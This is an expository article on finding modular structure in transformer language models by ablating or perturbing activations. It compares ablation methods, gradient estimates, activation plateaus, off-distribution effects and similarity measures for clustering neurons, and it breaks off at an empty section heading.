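# Discovering modular structure in transformers by ablating or perturbing activations

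## Transformers, interventions and the search for parts without labels

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its predictions are good, but no engineer decides which piece will handle grammar and which arithmetic. Researchers therefore have to find out whether the finished network has distinct working parts. One approach, which resembles the study of brain damage, is to switch off a small piece, record what changes in the output, repeat this for many pieces, and group the pieces whose removal has related effects. Switching a piece off is called ablation, and it usually means replacing the piece's activation (the number it computes for a given input) with zero or an average. Any deliberate change to an activation is a perturbation, and ablation is a perturbation that removes the information in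 the activation.

Searching for parts without labels is useful because nobody has to say beforehand what each part does. A large model does far more than anyone can list, and a search that starts from known behaviours will only find parts for those behaviours. However, clustering algorithms return groups from almost any data, including noise, so a grouping needs further evidence before it counts as a discovery about the model.

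### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes a text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For each position in the text the network carries along a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, the vector that the model stores for that token. Each layer then adds two more vectors to it, one from an attention block and one from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the state after layer i as

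r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the attention output and m(i) the MLP output. After the last layer an unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into one score per vocabulary token, the logits, and the softmax function rescales the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Because layers only ever add to the stream, a vector from layer 3 is still there at layer 30 unless something in between cancels it. Ablating a unit in layer 3 can therefore disturb any layer above.

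Attention blocks move information between positions, using several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from those positions, and adds the result to the current position's stream. As originally described, the transformer stacks all the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix, which makes the heads look interdependent. Elhage and colleagues showed that splitting this matrix into one piece per head, applying each piece to its own head's result, and adding up the products gives exactly the same output. Zeroing a head therefore removes one term from a sum and leaves the other heads in its layer unchanged.

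The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each one, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. A neuron is one entry in that longer list. A layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that much of the recent work uses, has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, or nearly 459,000 in all.

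### What can serve as a unit

An experiment of this kind needs units, the smallest parts it can switch off. Single coordinates of the residual stream are a poor choice because their axes are arbitrary. If we rotate the axes and apply the matching rotation to every matrix that takes input from the stream or adds output to it, the model's predictions stay exactly the same, but each coordinate holds a different mixture of information. Ablating coordinate 17 would have a different effect before and after the rotation, even though the model computes the same function.

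The axes defined by MLP neurons are not arbitrary. The nonlinear function acts on each entry of the activation vector separately, so rotating the vector beforehand would change what the layer computes. Elhage and colleagues call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. Attention heads are distinct because each has its own weights and attention pattern, although the coordinates inside a head are arbitrary.

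Contrary to what the rotation argument suggests, a few stream coordinates in large transformers hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, rotated a finished model and found only tiny changes in its loss, so the model did not need those particular axes. They suspected that the large values came from Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. Caples and Neuhaus tested this in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, which has no preferred axes. Excess kurtosis, a measure of how far a few values lie from the rest, passed 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent. The test covered only one very small model,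 but it suggests that a coordinate whose removal does great damage may owe its importance to the optimiser, so the damage alone is a poor reason to call it a working part.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond in unrelated contexts, and this is the standard objection to using them as units. A map without interpretations does not have to name such a neuron but still has to place it, and a neuron with two functions has effects that mix those of two groups. Elhage and colleagues reported little success with MLP neurons in 2021, and much of the field turned to a different unit.

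A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on a transformer's activations. Its encoder expresses an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary, and its decoder rebuilds the original vector from them. The dictionary entries, called latents or features, often respond to one recognisable thing, and an experimenter can ablate one by setting its coefficient to zero. However, the dictionary depends on how the autoencoder was trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed and counted a latent as shared if it had a close match in the other run (cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder directions). For a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. With nine seeds on a much smaller model, about 35% of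 latents appeared in only one run.

Dictionary size matters too. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found that latents from a large dictionary often break down into combinations of latents from a smaller one, so enlarging the dictionary had not produced indivisible units. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latents that recur across seeds carry most of what matters for prediction. It also reports that the unstable latents have weak individual effects and reflect small subspaces that recur across seeds, but that each run divides into different latents. The problem for an ablation map is therefore smaller than the 30% figure implies, though researchers still have to choose a dictionary before they start ablating.

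Neurons require no such choice, and the evidence for using them as units has improved. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that preserves subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B ("the parents" calls for "are", "the parent" for "is"). Using neuron activations gave sets about 100 times smaller than using the coordinates of the MLP's output, which are residual-stream coordinates, as the rotation argument predicts. With a better way of ranking units, around 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, on a par with autoencoder features. Agreement in four kinds of template sentence is a narrow test, but the result removes the main reason for assuming that neurons must be unsuitable.

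### From ablations to groups

Studies differ a good deal in their details, and most fit a common procedure:

1. Choose the units, such as all MLP neurons in a range of layers.
2. Intervene on each unit by ablating or otherwise perturbing it.
3. Record the effects over many prompts. The resulting list is the unit's effect profile.
4. Compute a similarity for every pair of units.
5. Cluster the units by similarity, then test the groups with new interventions on prompts that played no part in finding them.

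Ablating every neuron on every input often takes too much computation. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used ten million prompts in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, and ablating each Llama neuron on each prompt would take more than four trillion runs. They instead approximate the effect of zeroing a neuron by multiplying its activation by the slope of the log-probability of the model's top prediction with respect to that activation. One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for all neurons. They run real ablations only at the testing stage.

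Clustering usually works on a graph, a set of nodes connected by edges. Here the nodes are units, and each edge has a weight that measures how strongly two units belong together. The adjacency matrix is a table of all the weights, with one row and one column per unit. Shilov and colleagues start from how often two neurons both rank among the most influential for a prompt, and correct for the fact that neurons that often rank highly will often coincide by chance. Suppose two neurons each rank among the most influential on 1% of ten million prompts. If they were unrelated, they would coincide on about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. If they coincide on 1,300, the count is about 9.5 standard deviations above chance, a z-score of 9.5, which exceeds the study's cut-off of 8 for drawing an edge.

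Testing needs a measure of how far an intervention moved the prediction. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the original distribution p and the distribution q after the intervention,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) · ln( p(t) / q(t) )

with the sum running over all tokens t. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Say a model gives "apple" 0.8 and "orange" 0.2, and an ablation changes these to 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence is 0.8 × ln 2 + 0.2 × ln(1/3), or 0.55 − 0.22 = 0.33. Shilov and colleagues count a removal as damaging from 0.7 upwards and a prediction as preserved up to 0.2. The ablation in the example falls between the two thresholds even though the model's favourite token has switched. If "apple" had dropped to 0.2, the divergence would be 0.83 and the removal would count.

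KL divergence suits a search without labels because it compares whole distributions, so nobody has to choose a right answer. Arora and colleagues score their sets by the difference between the logits for the correct and incorrect verb forms, which only makes sense once the task is fixed. KL divergence has no upper limit, which makes scores awkward to compare across tasks, so *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) uses a related measure that is bounded.

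### Three meanings of "without labels"

A method can leave open which behaviours it will find, or researchers can choose them in advance, as Mondorf and colleagues did. They trained a 58-million-parameter transformer on ten string-editing operations, such as copying and reversing, and searched for the subnetwork behind each. Shilov and colleagues start with prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, and with no list of functions. However, they added about 500,000 curated prompts aimed at behaviours already known to depend on few neurons, so the discovery data reflects some prior knowledge.

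Labels can also enter later, when researchers choose settings. Someone who tries six versions of a clustering and keeps the one whose groups look most like grammar and arithmetic has used labels, whatever the prompts were. Shilov and colleagues avoided this choice by pooling the groups from all six granularity settings they ran. They did make light use of labels when they checked their influence estimate against neurons that earlier work had linked to arithmetic. The estimate recovered 17 of 28 for plain addition, which they took as support for using it.

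Groups must also be evaluated by a measurement such as KL divergence, rather than by whether a reader finds their prompts coherent. Shilov and colleagues run their causal tests first, then have a language model describe the groups that passed. They warn that these descriptions may be inaccurate or too broad, but the share of prompts their groups explain does not depend on them. A study that clustered blindly and then offered ten well-chosen examples as proof would meet the condition on behaviours but not the one on evaluation.

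### Modules, circuits and features

People often confuse three terms for parts of a network. Leask and colleagues define a feature as an interpretable property of the input that the model computes, such as a sentence being in French. The term refers to content, so a feature without an interpretation is close to a contradiction, although users of sparse autoencoders call every latent a feature.

A circuit is defined only relative to a task. Mondorf and colleagues describe it as the minimal subgraph of a model's computation that is responsible for the model's behaviour on that task. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes.

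A module can be defined without reference to a task or an interpretation. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) treats a module as a cluster of units that function similarly, and offers this as a workable basis for experiments without claiming to settle what a module is. A stricter usage helps when the question is whether the clusters are real. In this usage, a clustering algorithm returns communities, which are candidate modules. A community becomes a module once interventions have shown that it works as a partly separate unit of computation. A structural map then records which units group together and which groups influence which others, but not what any of them mean.

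A circuit may run through several modules, each of which may also be part of many other circuits. Mondorf and colleagues report that, in the string-editing model, the circuits for echoing, repeating and swapping also did well at plain copying.

### Where the question comes from

The idea of finding a system's parts from their interactions alone goes back at least to Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, decent insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours the temperature is even within each room, and after a few days it is even throughout the building. If the rates of heat flow between every pair of cubicles are put in a table, with the cubicles listed room by room, the large numbers form square blocks along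 the diagonal and the numbers elsewhere are small. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in aggregate, so after the first few hours one thermometer per room is enough.

If units replace cubicles and edge weights replace heat flow, the table becomes an adjacency matrix. Clustering is a search for the ordering that makes the blocks visible. The two propositions about behaviour transfer less easily, because they describe systems settling towards equilibrium, whereas a transformer computes each prediction in a single pass from first layer to last. There is also no guarantee that the blocks exist. Simon thought that very few conceivable systems have them, although many systems in nature do. He also allowed for exceptions, such as consumption in an economy, which has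 strong links to most other sectors. Transformers seem to have similar exceptions. Shilov and colleagues found 17 "always on" neurons, each among the most influential on more than a fifth of prompts, and removed them from the groups.

The idea of intervening on a network to learn what its parts do comes from neuroscience. Neurologists have long inferred what a brain region does from what patients lose when it is damaged. The most persuasive cases come in pairs, where one injury impairs recognising objects but spares reaching for them and another injury does the reverse. Lange and colleagues note that many early experiments on artificial networks tried to reproduce the brain's division between "what" and "where" pathways, with the two roles specified in advance.

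Later work clustered networks after training, with no roles specified. From 2018 Watanabe and colleagues grouped units by the similarity of their incoming and outgoing weights, and in 2021 Filan and colleagues looked for groups that were densely connected internally and sparsely connected to each other. Weights are convenient because no input has to run through the network, but they are an unreliable guide to function, because even extremely sparse connections between groups do not always keep their functions separate, as Béna and Goodman found in 2021. Lange and colleagues therefore clustered units by their responses to inputs and their effects on outputs, in simple fully connected networks far smaller than any current language model. The 2026 work on Llama-3.1-8B applies the same basic method to a transformer with eight billion parameters and adds direct ablation tests of the groups it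 finds.

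## What removing or disturbing a unit measures

The measured effect of an ablation depends on which value the experimenter puts in place of the unit's activation. Write h(x) for the unit's activation on prompt x, M(x) for the model's prediction, and M(x, v) for the prediction when the experimenter fixes the unit at v and lets everything downstream recompute. The effect is D(M(x), M(x, v)), where D is some measure of difference such as the KL divergence. Four choices of v are common:

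| Ablation | Value of v | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Dependence on the unit having any output at all |
| Mean | the average of h(x′) over a reference set of prompts | Dependence on how this prompt's activation departs from the usual one |
| Resample | h(x′) for a randomly drawn prompt x′ | Dependence on the activation belonging to this prompt and not another |
| Optimal | the constant a that minimises the average of D(M(x), M(x, a)) over prompts | The damage that remains with the best possible constant |

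Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced optimal ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with the constant that does the least damage on average. They prove that no other replacement chosen without looking at the prompt can do less average damage. A random replacement picks among constants, so on average it can't do better than the best one. There is no formula for the best constant, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

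### A neuron that never changes

Suppose a neuron's activation has a mean of 5 and lies between 4.9 and 5.1 on every prompt. The neuron adds this number times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. Zero ablation removes about 5w from the stream, which can do a lot of damage. Mean ablation shifts the stream by at most 0.1w and changes almost nothing.

Zero ablation would cluster this neuron with units whose removal damages every prompt, while mean ablation would cluster it with units whose removal has little effect, or exclude it if the study discards weak units. Resample and optimal ablation would group it as mean ablation does, because the neuron's value on another prompt and the best constant are both also near 5.

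Both results are correct. The model depends on the neuron's output as a fixed offset, but that output gives later layers no information about the prompt. The zero-ablation result is the relevant one for shrinking the model by deleting neurons, while mean ablation is the better guide to which units process which information.

Mean ablation can set a neuron to a value it never takes. If a neuron is at 0 on half of all prompts and at 10 on the rest, its mean is 5. Resampling inserts only values that occur, but half the draws leave this neuron unchanged, so the experimenter has to average over many draws.

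### How much the choice matters in practice

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a unit's activation can do damage. Deletion removes information about the prompt, while spoofing inserts misleading information, so that later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one or unlike anything seen in training. All four methods delete information, and optimal ablation spoofs the least.

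The paper compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. By the paper's reasoning, most of the damage the older methods measured was spoofing. However, this reasoning also counts the loss of a needed offset as spoofing, as with the constant neuron, and some researchers will want to know about that loss.

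The methods also rank components differently. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with that of counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement activation from a matching sentence with different names. Counterfactual ablation disturbs little besides the names, but it can't be used in a search without tasks because someone has to design the matching sentences. Its ranking correlated at 0.91 with optimal ablation, about 0.83 with mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 with zero ablation.

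Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, tested peak ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value. To find that value, they sorted the neuron's activations into narrow bins and took the midpoint of the fullest bin. They ablated randomly chosen coordinates inside attention heads, 10% more at a time. With half of them ablated in Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% under peak ablation, 49.7% under mean ablation and 48.0% under zero ablation. Under three versions of resampling, it fell to between 17.9% and 27.0%.

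Centring on the peak had only a small advantage, and not in every test. In a vision transformer, the peak, mean and zero methods did not differ significantly. In the text model RoBERTa, zero ablation kept more accuracy than peak ablation at 90% ablation (11.2% against 6.4%). Most of the coordinates have values centred near zero, so the three methods often insert nearly the same number. The resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, which may explain some of the damage they did. Coordinates inside a head are also arbitrary, by the earlier rotation argument, so the result may not carry over to MLP neurons.

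Those comparisons are from 2024, and newer evidence is more reassuring about zero ablation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found the units that mattered for each of six tasks in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. They then ablated each task's set and measured the drop in accuracy on every task. Across the 180 measurements, the drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 when the units were whole heads and MLP blocks. For neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they selected them.

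So the choice matters more for neurons, which most unlabelled maps use as units. Each measurement also pools a set of neurons, so a few near-constant ones could switch clusters without changing the correlation much.

### Small perturbations and the gradient estimate

A perturbation can also be small. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) changes a residual-stream vector x to x + αd, where d is a direction of length one and α is the size of the change, and records the KL divergence as α grows. For a single neuron, this means changing h to h + α.

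When the change is tiny, the slope of the output with respect to h predicts its effect. The gradient estimate applies the same rule to changes that are not tiny. For an output m and a replacement value v,

m(v) − m(h) ≈ (v − h) × ∂m/∂h

For zero ablation v is 0, so the estimated change is −h × ∂m/∂h. This is activation times gradient, apart from the sign.

The estimate therefore depends on the choice of ablation. If the slope for the constant neuron is 0.2, the estimated effect is 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 for zeroing and at most 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for mean ablation. Shilov and colleagues use zeroing, so a constant neuron can rank as influential in their data unless their filter for "always on" neurons removes it.

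The estimate fails when the slope at the current activation differs from the slope between that activation and its replacement. Suppose the output is min(h, 1), which rises with h until h = 1 and then stays flat. At h = 3 the slope is 0, so activation times gradient gives 3 × 0 = 0, but setting h to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. Actually perturbing h by a small amount also misses this effect, because the output stays at 1 until h falls below 1.

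This is called saturation, and it can occur even when the function is smooth. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which removing the input changes the output by 0.993, although the slope at the starting point is only 0.034. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) tested hand-built recurrent networks with adjustable saturation. Multiplying input by gradient gave every input a score of zero once saturation was almost complete.

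The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the path between the two values. From 0 to 3, the slope of min(h, 1) is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the estimate is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is exact. In practice, researchers sample a few points. Li and Subramani use five, although their path runs between the embeddings of two prompts. In this example, five evenly spaced points (0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4) have slopes of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the estimate is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which is a little high but much better than 0. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that, at the model's readout, the slope at the midpoint gives a closer estimate of the true effect than the slope at the starting point. In this example, though, the midpoint is 1.5, where the slope is also 0.

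Attention also saturates. When a head gives nearly all of its attention to one earlier position, small changes barely move the attention weights, so the slope is close to zero. *AtP* (2024) found that this caused many false negatives. It greatly reduced them by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using slopes only for the rest of the network.

The estimate can also be too high. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and real effects for connections between components and found a fairly weak relationship (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the real effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) still describes the size of the error as an open problem, and suggests measuring a few effects exactly and using them to correct the remaining estimates. For an unlabelled map, that sample should include units with estimates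 near zero, because checking only units with high estimates would catch false alarms but miss saturated units.

### How far an activation can move before the output reacts

Saturation is likely to matter in language models because they seem to have flat stretches around ordinary activations. In an interim report from Apollo Research, Stefan Heimersheim (2024) rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small in random directions without changing their length. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When he started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change immediately. He called the flat stretches activation plateaus and warned that they might have a trivial explanation.

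In *activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the cause of these plateaus in GPT-2 Large. They moved an activation gradually between its values on two prompts that differed only in the last token. For some pairs, the output hardly changed at first, then switched abruptly and hardly changed again. The plateaus became flatter with every extra layer between the intervention and the measurement. Freezing the MLP outputs removed them, while freezing the attention outputs made little difference. The MLPs' slopes were low on the plateaus and peaked at the boundary between them, so a gradient taken at an ordinary activation will often understate the effect of a large replacement.

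Sensitivity also depends on the direction of the perturbation. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated layer-2 activations in six models and recorded the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest rotation that changes the second-to-last layer's activations by more than a set threshold. In preliminary work using KL divergence, they found that some directions were up to 70 times as sensitive as others.

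They then compared single directions with mixtures of two. Some directions were random, and others came from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They fitted an exponent p, where p = 2 means that a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as its parts would suggest and a higher value means that it needs a larger perturbation. Random directions gave about 2 and contrastive ones about 2.3. At 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions breaks the plateau when the sine of the angle is only about 5% larger than for either direction alone. All six models showed this slight extra sensitivity to particular directions.

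These experiments moved whole residual-stream vectors, and ablating one neuron usually moves the stream much less. Many single-neuron ablations probably stay on the plateau, which would make their effect profiles small and noisy. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) is consistent with this. Moving from one prompt's activation to another's typically crossed only one boundary in the output, while hundreds or thousands of MLP gates, which switch neurons on and off, changed sign. A study that uses small perturbations should therefore try several sizes before concluding that a unit does nothing.

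### What to record

Every effect also depends on D. For example, an ablation might leave the correct next token's probability at 0.5 while changing the probabilities of two wrong tokens from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.4. The loss, the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, stays at 0.69, and accuracy does not change, but the KL divergence from the clean prediction is 0.42. KL is the better choice here for a search without task labels, because it reflects the change in what the model computes.

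KL does not measure whether a change improved the model's predictions. Removing a unit can correct a mistake and produce the same KL as removing another unit that causes one, but the loss falls in the first case and rises in the second. Loss on ordinary text needs no human labels, since the text supplies the next token. Li and Janson still compare the ablated model's predictions with the full model's rather than with the correct answers, because they aim to explain the model, including its mistakes.

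KL also cannot be used for the gradient estimate. It has its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient at the clean activation is zero for every unit, saturated or not. The log-probability that Shilov and colleagues use does not have this problem.

Another measure that needs no labels is the distance between the clean and ablated residual streams in a later layer. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) preferred this distance to KL because plots of KL tend to hide the plateaus. The distance includes changes that have not reached the output, even those that no later layer uses. A few coordinates of the stream have very large values and can dominate the distance.

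Studies of a known task usually measure the effect on the model's prediction of the correct token. Accuracy is the coarsest measure, since it does not change when the token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.55. The token's logit is finer but can mislead, because adding 2 to every logit raises it without changing any probabilities. Loss and the correct token's logit can therefore disagree about which units matter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends the difference between the correct token's logit and a distractor's. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions and subtracts the average change across all four options from the correct option's change.

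### The off-distribution objection

Ablating a unit may put the network in a state that no prompt ever produces. Zeroing a neuron whose activation is always near 5 does this, for example. The measured effect may then reflect how the network breaks down in unusual conditions more than the unit's normal role. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) had to keep more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation, and attributes the difference to this problem. A review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), describes mean ablation as only a partial solution.

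Even realistic replacement values can create combinations of activations that no prompt produces, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations of two neurons, plotted against each other over all prompts, fill a disc of radius r around zero. One prompt gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Copying the first neuron's value from the first prompt into the second, as resample ablation does, gives (r, r). This point is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc, although each value occurs on a real prompt. Grant and colleagues prove that this can happen for almost any shape except a box lined up with the neuron axes.

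One reply is that an unusual state is often harmless. If the next matrix multiplies the unusual part by zero, nothing downstream changes. Grant and colleagues call an unusual state "pernicious" only when it activates a pathway that ordinary prompts never use. Such a pathway can produce the expected result by the wrong mechanism.

Networks also seem to partly correct unusual states. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. They could tell the two apart almost perfectly at the best layers using only how much a block of layers lengthened each vector (AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997 in three models, where 0.5 is guessing). The artificial vectors behaved more like real ones after passing through more layers. This correction limits the harm from an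 unusual replacement, but it means a measured effect is what remains after later layers have compensated, a problem related to self-repair.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) provide the most direct evidence on distortion. They built hidden pathways into four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each hidden unit had a threshold just above the highest value that any test prompt reached, so it stayed inactive until an intervention pushed the network into an unusual state. By switching the pathways off, they could see which interventions had succeeded only because of them.

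They also devised a test for unmodified models. It repeats the intervention while keeping each later MLP neuron within its range in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The loss was larger than a typical preference in at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions. For patching a whole activation vector, the figure was zero in every model and task.

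That is encouraging, but the test can miss interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism. On the planted pathways, it detected 80 to 94% of them when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of values was unusual. The disc example produces unusual combinations. The 0.8% also doesn't apply directly to ablation, because the interventions tested were patches and learned changes to the residual stream.

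Liu and Chen's results also show that discarding interventions whose altered activations are far from normal does not reliably remove those that succeed through the wrong mechanism. On sentences that call for "he" or "she", nearest-neighbour distance did worse than chance at detecting these successes (AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46), because they tended to lie closer to normal activations than the genuine ones.

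The clearest warning sign came when Liu and Chen excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal and then used an optimiser to search for interventions. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of these interventions' successes on subject–verb agreement seemed to depend on out-of-range activity. Zero and mean ablation involve no search, which counts in their favour. Optimal ablation does search, but it uses a single constant for all prompts, which leaves it little room to exploit an abnormal pathway.

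Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that part of a patching effect depends on the state of other components, and that this part grows with the distance between the original and replacement values. It is negligible where the model is close to linear between those values. Zeroing the constant neuron changes its value by 5, while replacing it with its mean changes it by at most 0.1, so the zero-ablation profile is much more exposed to this dependence on other components.

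None of these studies clustered units by their ablation effects, so they do not show how often changing the replacement value would move a unit from one community to another. A researcher can check this by building the profiles twice, once with zero ablation and once with mean ablation. If a community appears only under zero ablation, its units may share only a large constant output.

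## When two units count as functionally alike

An effect profile describes a single unit, so grouping units also requires deciding which pairs are alike. Upstream similarity compares how two units respond to inputs, and downstream similarity compares how they affect the model's outputs. When Lange and colleagues compared several measures in 2022, the upstream and downstream groups mostly did not match. They had expected a match, which was reasonable because a unit that responds to plural nouns, for example, ought to be useful for predicting plural verbs.

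### Four measures

Write h_i(x) for the activation of unit i on input x, and let each sum below run over K inputs. Activation covariance is large when two units rise and fall together:

cov(i, j) = | Σ (h_i(x) − h̄_i) (h_j(x) − h̄_j) | / (K − 1)

where h̄_i is the unit's mean activation. Input sensitivity is large when the same small changes to an input move both units:

in(i, j) = | Σ u_i(x) · u_j(x) | / K

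Here u_i(x) lists the slopes of unit i with respect to each part of the input, such as each pixel of an image. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Covariance and input sensitivity are both upstream measures, because neither depends on what happens after the units.

Output sensitivity is the downstream counterpart:

out(i, j) = | Σ g_i(x) · g_j(x) | / K

where g_i(x) lists the slopes of every output with respect to unit i. The other downstream measure uses the loss L:

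hess(i, j) = | Σ ∂²L / ∂h_i ∂h_j | / K

The Hessian used here is a table of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the network's activations, whereas in machine learning the derivatives are usually with respect to its weights. Each entry measures how fast the loss's slope with respect to unit i changes as unit j changes, so it is large when the importance of one unit depends on the other. The idea of looking at this dependence comes from the engineer Hod Lipson, who argued in 2007 that a part's function is less localised the more its contribution depends on things outside it.

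Each measure also has a normalised version, making eight measures in all. The normalised version divides S(i, j) by √(S(i, i) · S(j, j)), which puts every similarity between 0 and 1 and stops a few highly variable units from dominating. Covariance, for example, becomes the absolute value of the correlation.

Because the absolute value is taken after the sum, two units that have the same effect on half of the inputs and opposite effects on the other half have an output sensitivity of zero. Two units with opposite effects on every input score as highly as two units with identical effects.

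### Four units on four prompts

Suppose a model has two outputs and four units. On four prompts, units A and B each have activations (1, 1, 0, 0), while C and D each have (1, 0, 1, 0). A and C add their activations to the logit of output 1, and B and D add theirs to the logit of output 2.

Every unit has a mean of 1/2. For A and B, the product of the deviations is 1/4 on each prompt, so the covariance is 1/3. For A and C, the products are 1/4, −1/4, −1/4 and 1/4, which add up to zero. Covariance therefore gives the groups {A, B} and {C, D}. The slopes of the two outputs are (1, 0) for A and C and (0, 1) for B and D, so A and C have a similarity of 1, while A and B have a similarity of 0. Output sensitivity therefore gives the groups {A, C} and {B, D}.

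Both groupings are correct, because A and B carry the same information about the prompt, and A and C change the same output. If we average the normalised measures, A is as similar to B as it is to C, and the four units form a ring with no natural place to divide it. Watanabe and colleagues' combined weight similarity could hide this kind of disagreement between the measures.

The Hessian gives a third result. With a softmax over the two outputs, both have probability 0.5 on every prompt, and the second derivative is 0.25 for A and C and −0.25 for A and B. After taking absolute values, all four units are equally similar, because the two probabilities must sum to one and raising output 2 therefore lowers output 1. This coupling matters much less with a large vocabulary. If two tokens each have probability 0.1, two units that each push a different one have a normalised similarity of only 0.11.

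In this example, whether ablation compares the units' downstream effects depends on what the experimenter records. Zeroing A on the first prompt changes the probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.27 and 0.73, a KL divergence of 0.12. Zeroing B instead changes them to 0.73 and 0.27, which gives the same divergence. Zeroing a unit that is already at zero changes nothing. The KL profiles are therefore (0.12, 0.12, 0, 0) for A and B and (0.12, 0, 0.12, 0) for C and D, which produce the same groups as covariance.

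Recording the change in each output's logit on each prompt keeps the direction of the effect. The groups become {A, C} and {B, D}, although A and C now have a cosine similarity of only 0.5 because they overlap on one prompt. The table adds mean ablation, which sets each unit to 1/2.

| What the researcher compares | Resulting groups |
|---|---|
| Activation covariance | {A, B} and {C, D} |
| Output sensitivity | {A, C} and {B, D} |
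| Loss Hessian | all four together |
| Zero ablation, KL on each prompt | {A, B} and {C, D} |
| Zero ablation, each logit on each prompt | {A, C} and {B, D} |
| Mean ablation, KL on each prompt | all four together |
| Mean ablation, each logit on each prompt | no two alike |

The mean-ablation rows depend partly on the example's symmetry. Every replacement moves a logit up or down by 0.5, and from a 50:50 prediction both directions give the same KL. Still, the zero-ablation rows show a general problem with using a list of KL values, which can show when a unit matters but not what it does. Anyone building an unlabelled map should keep the change in many individual logits, or at least test whether the groups persist when those changes are kept.

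The same caution applies to Shilov and colleagues' graph, since two neurons can be influential on the same prompts but have different effects.

### How often the two views disagree

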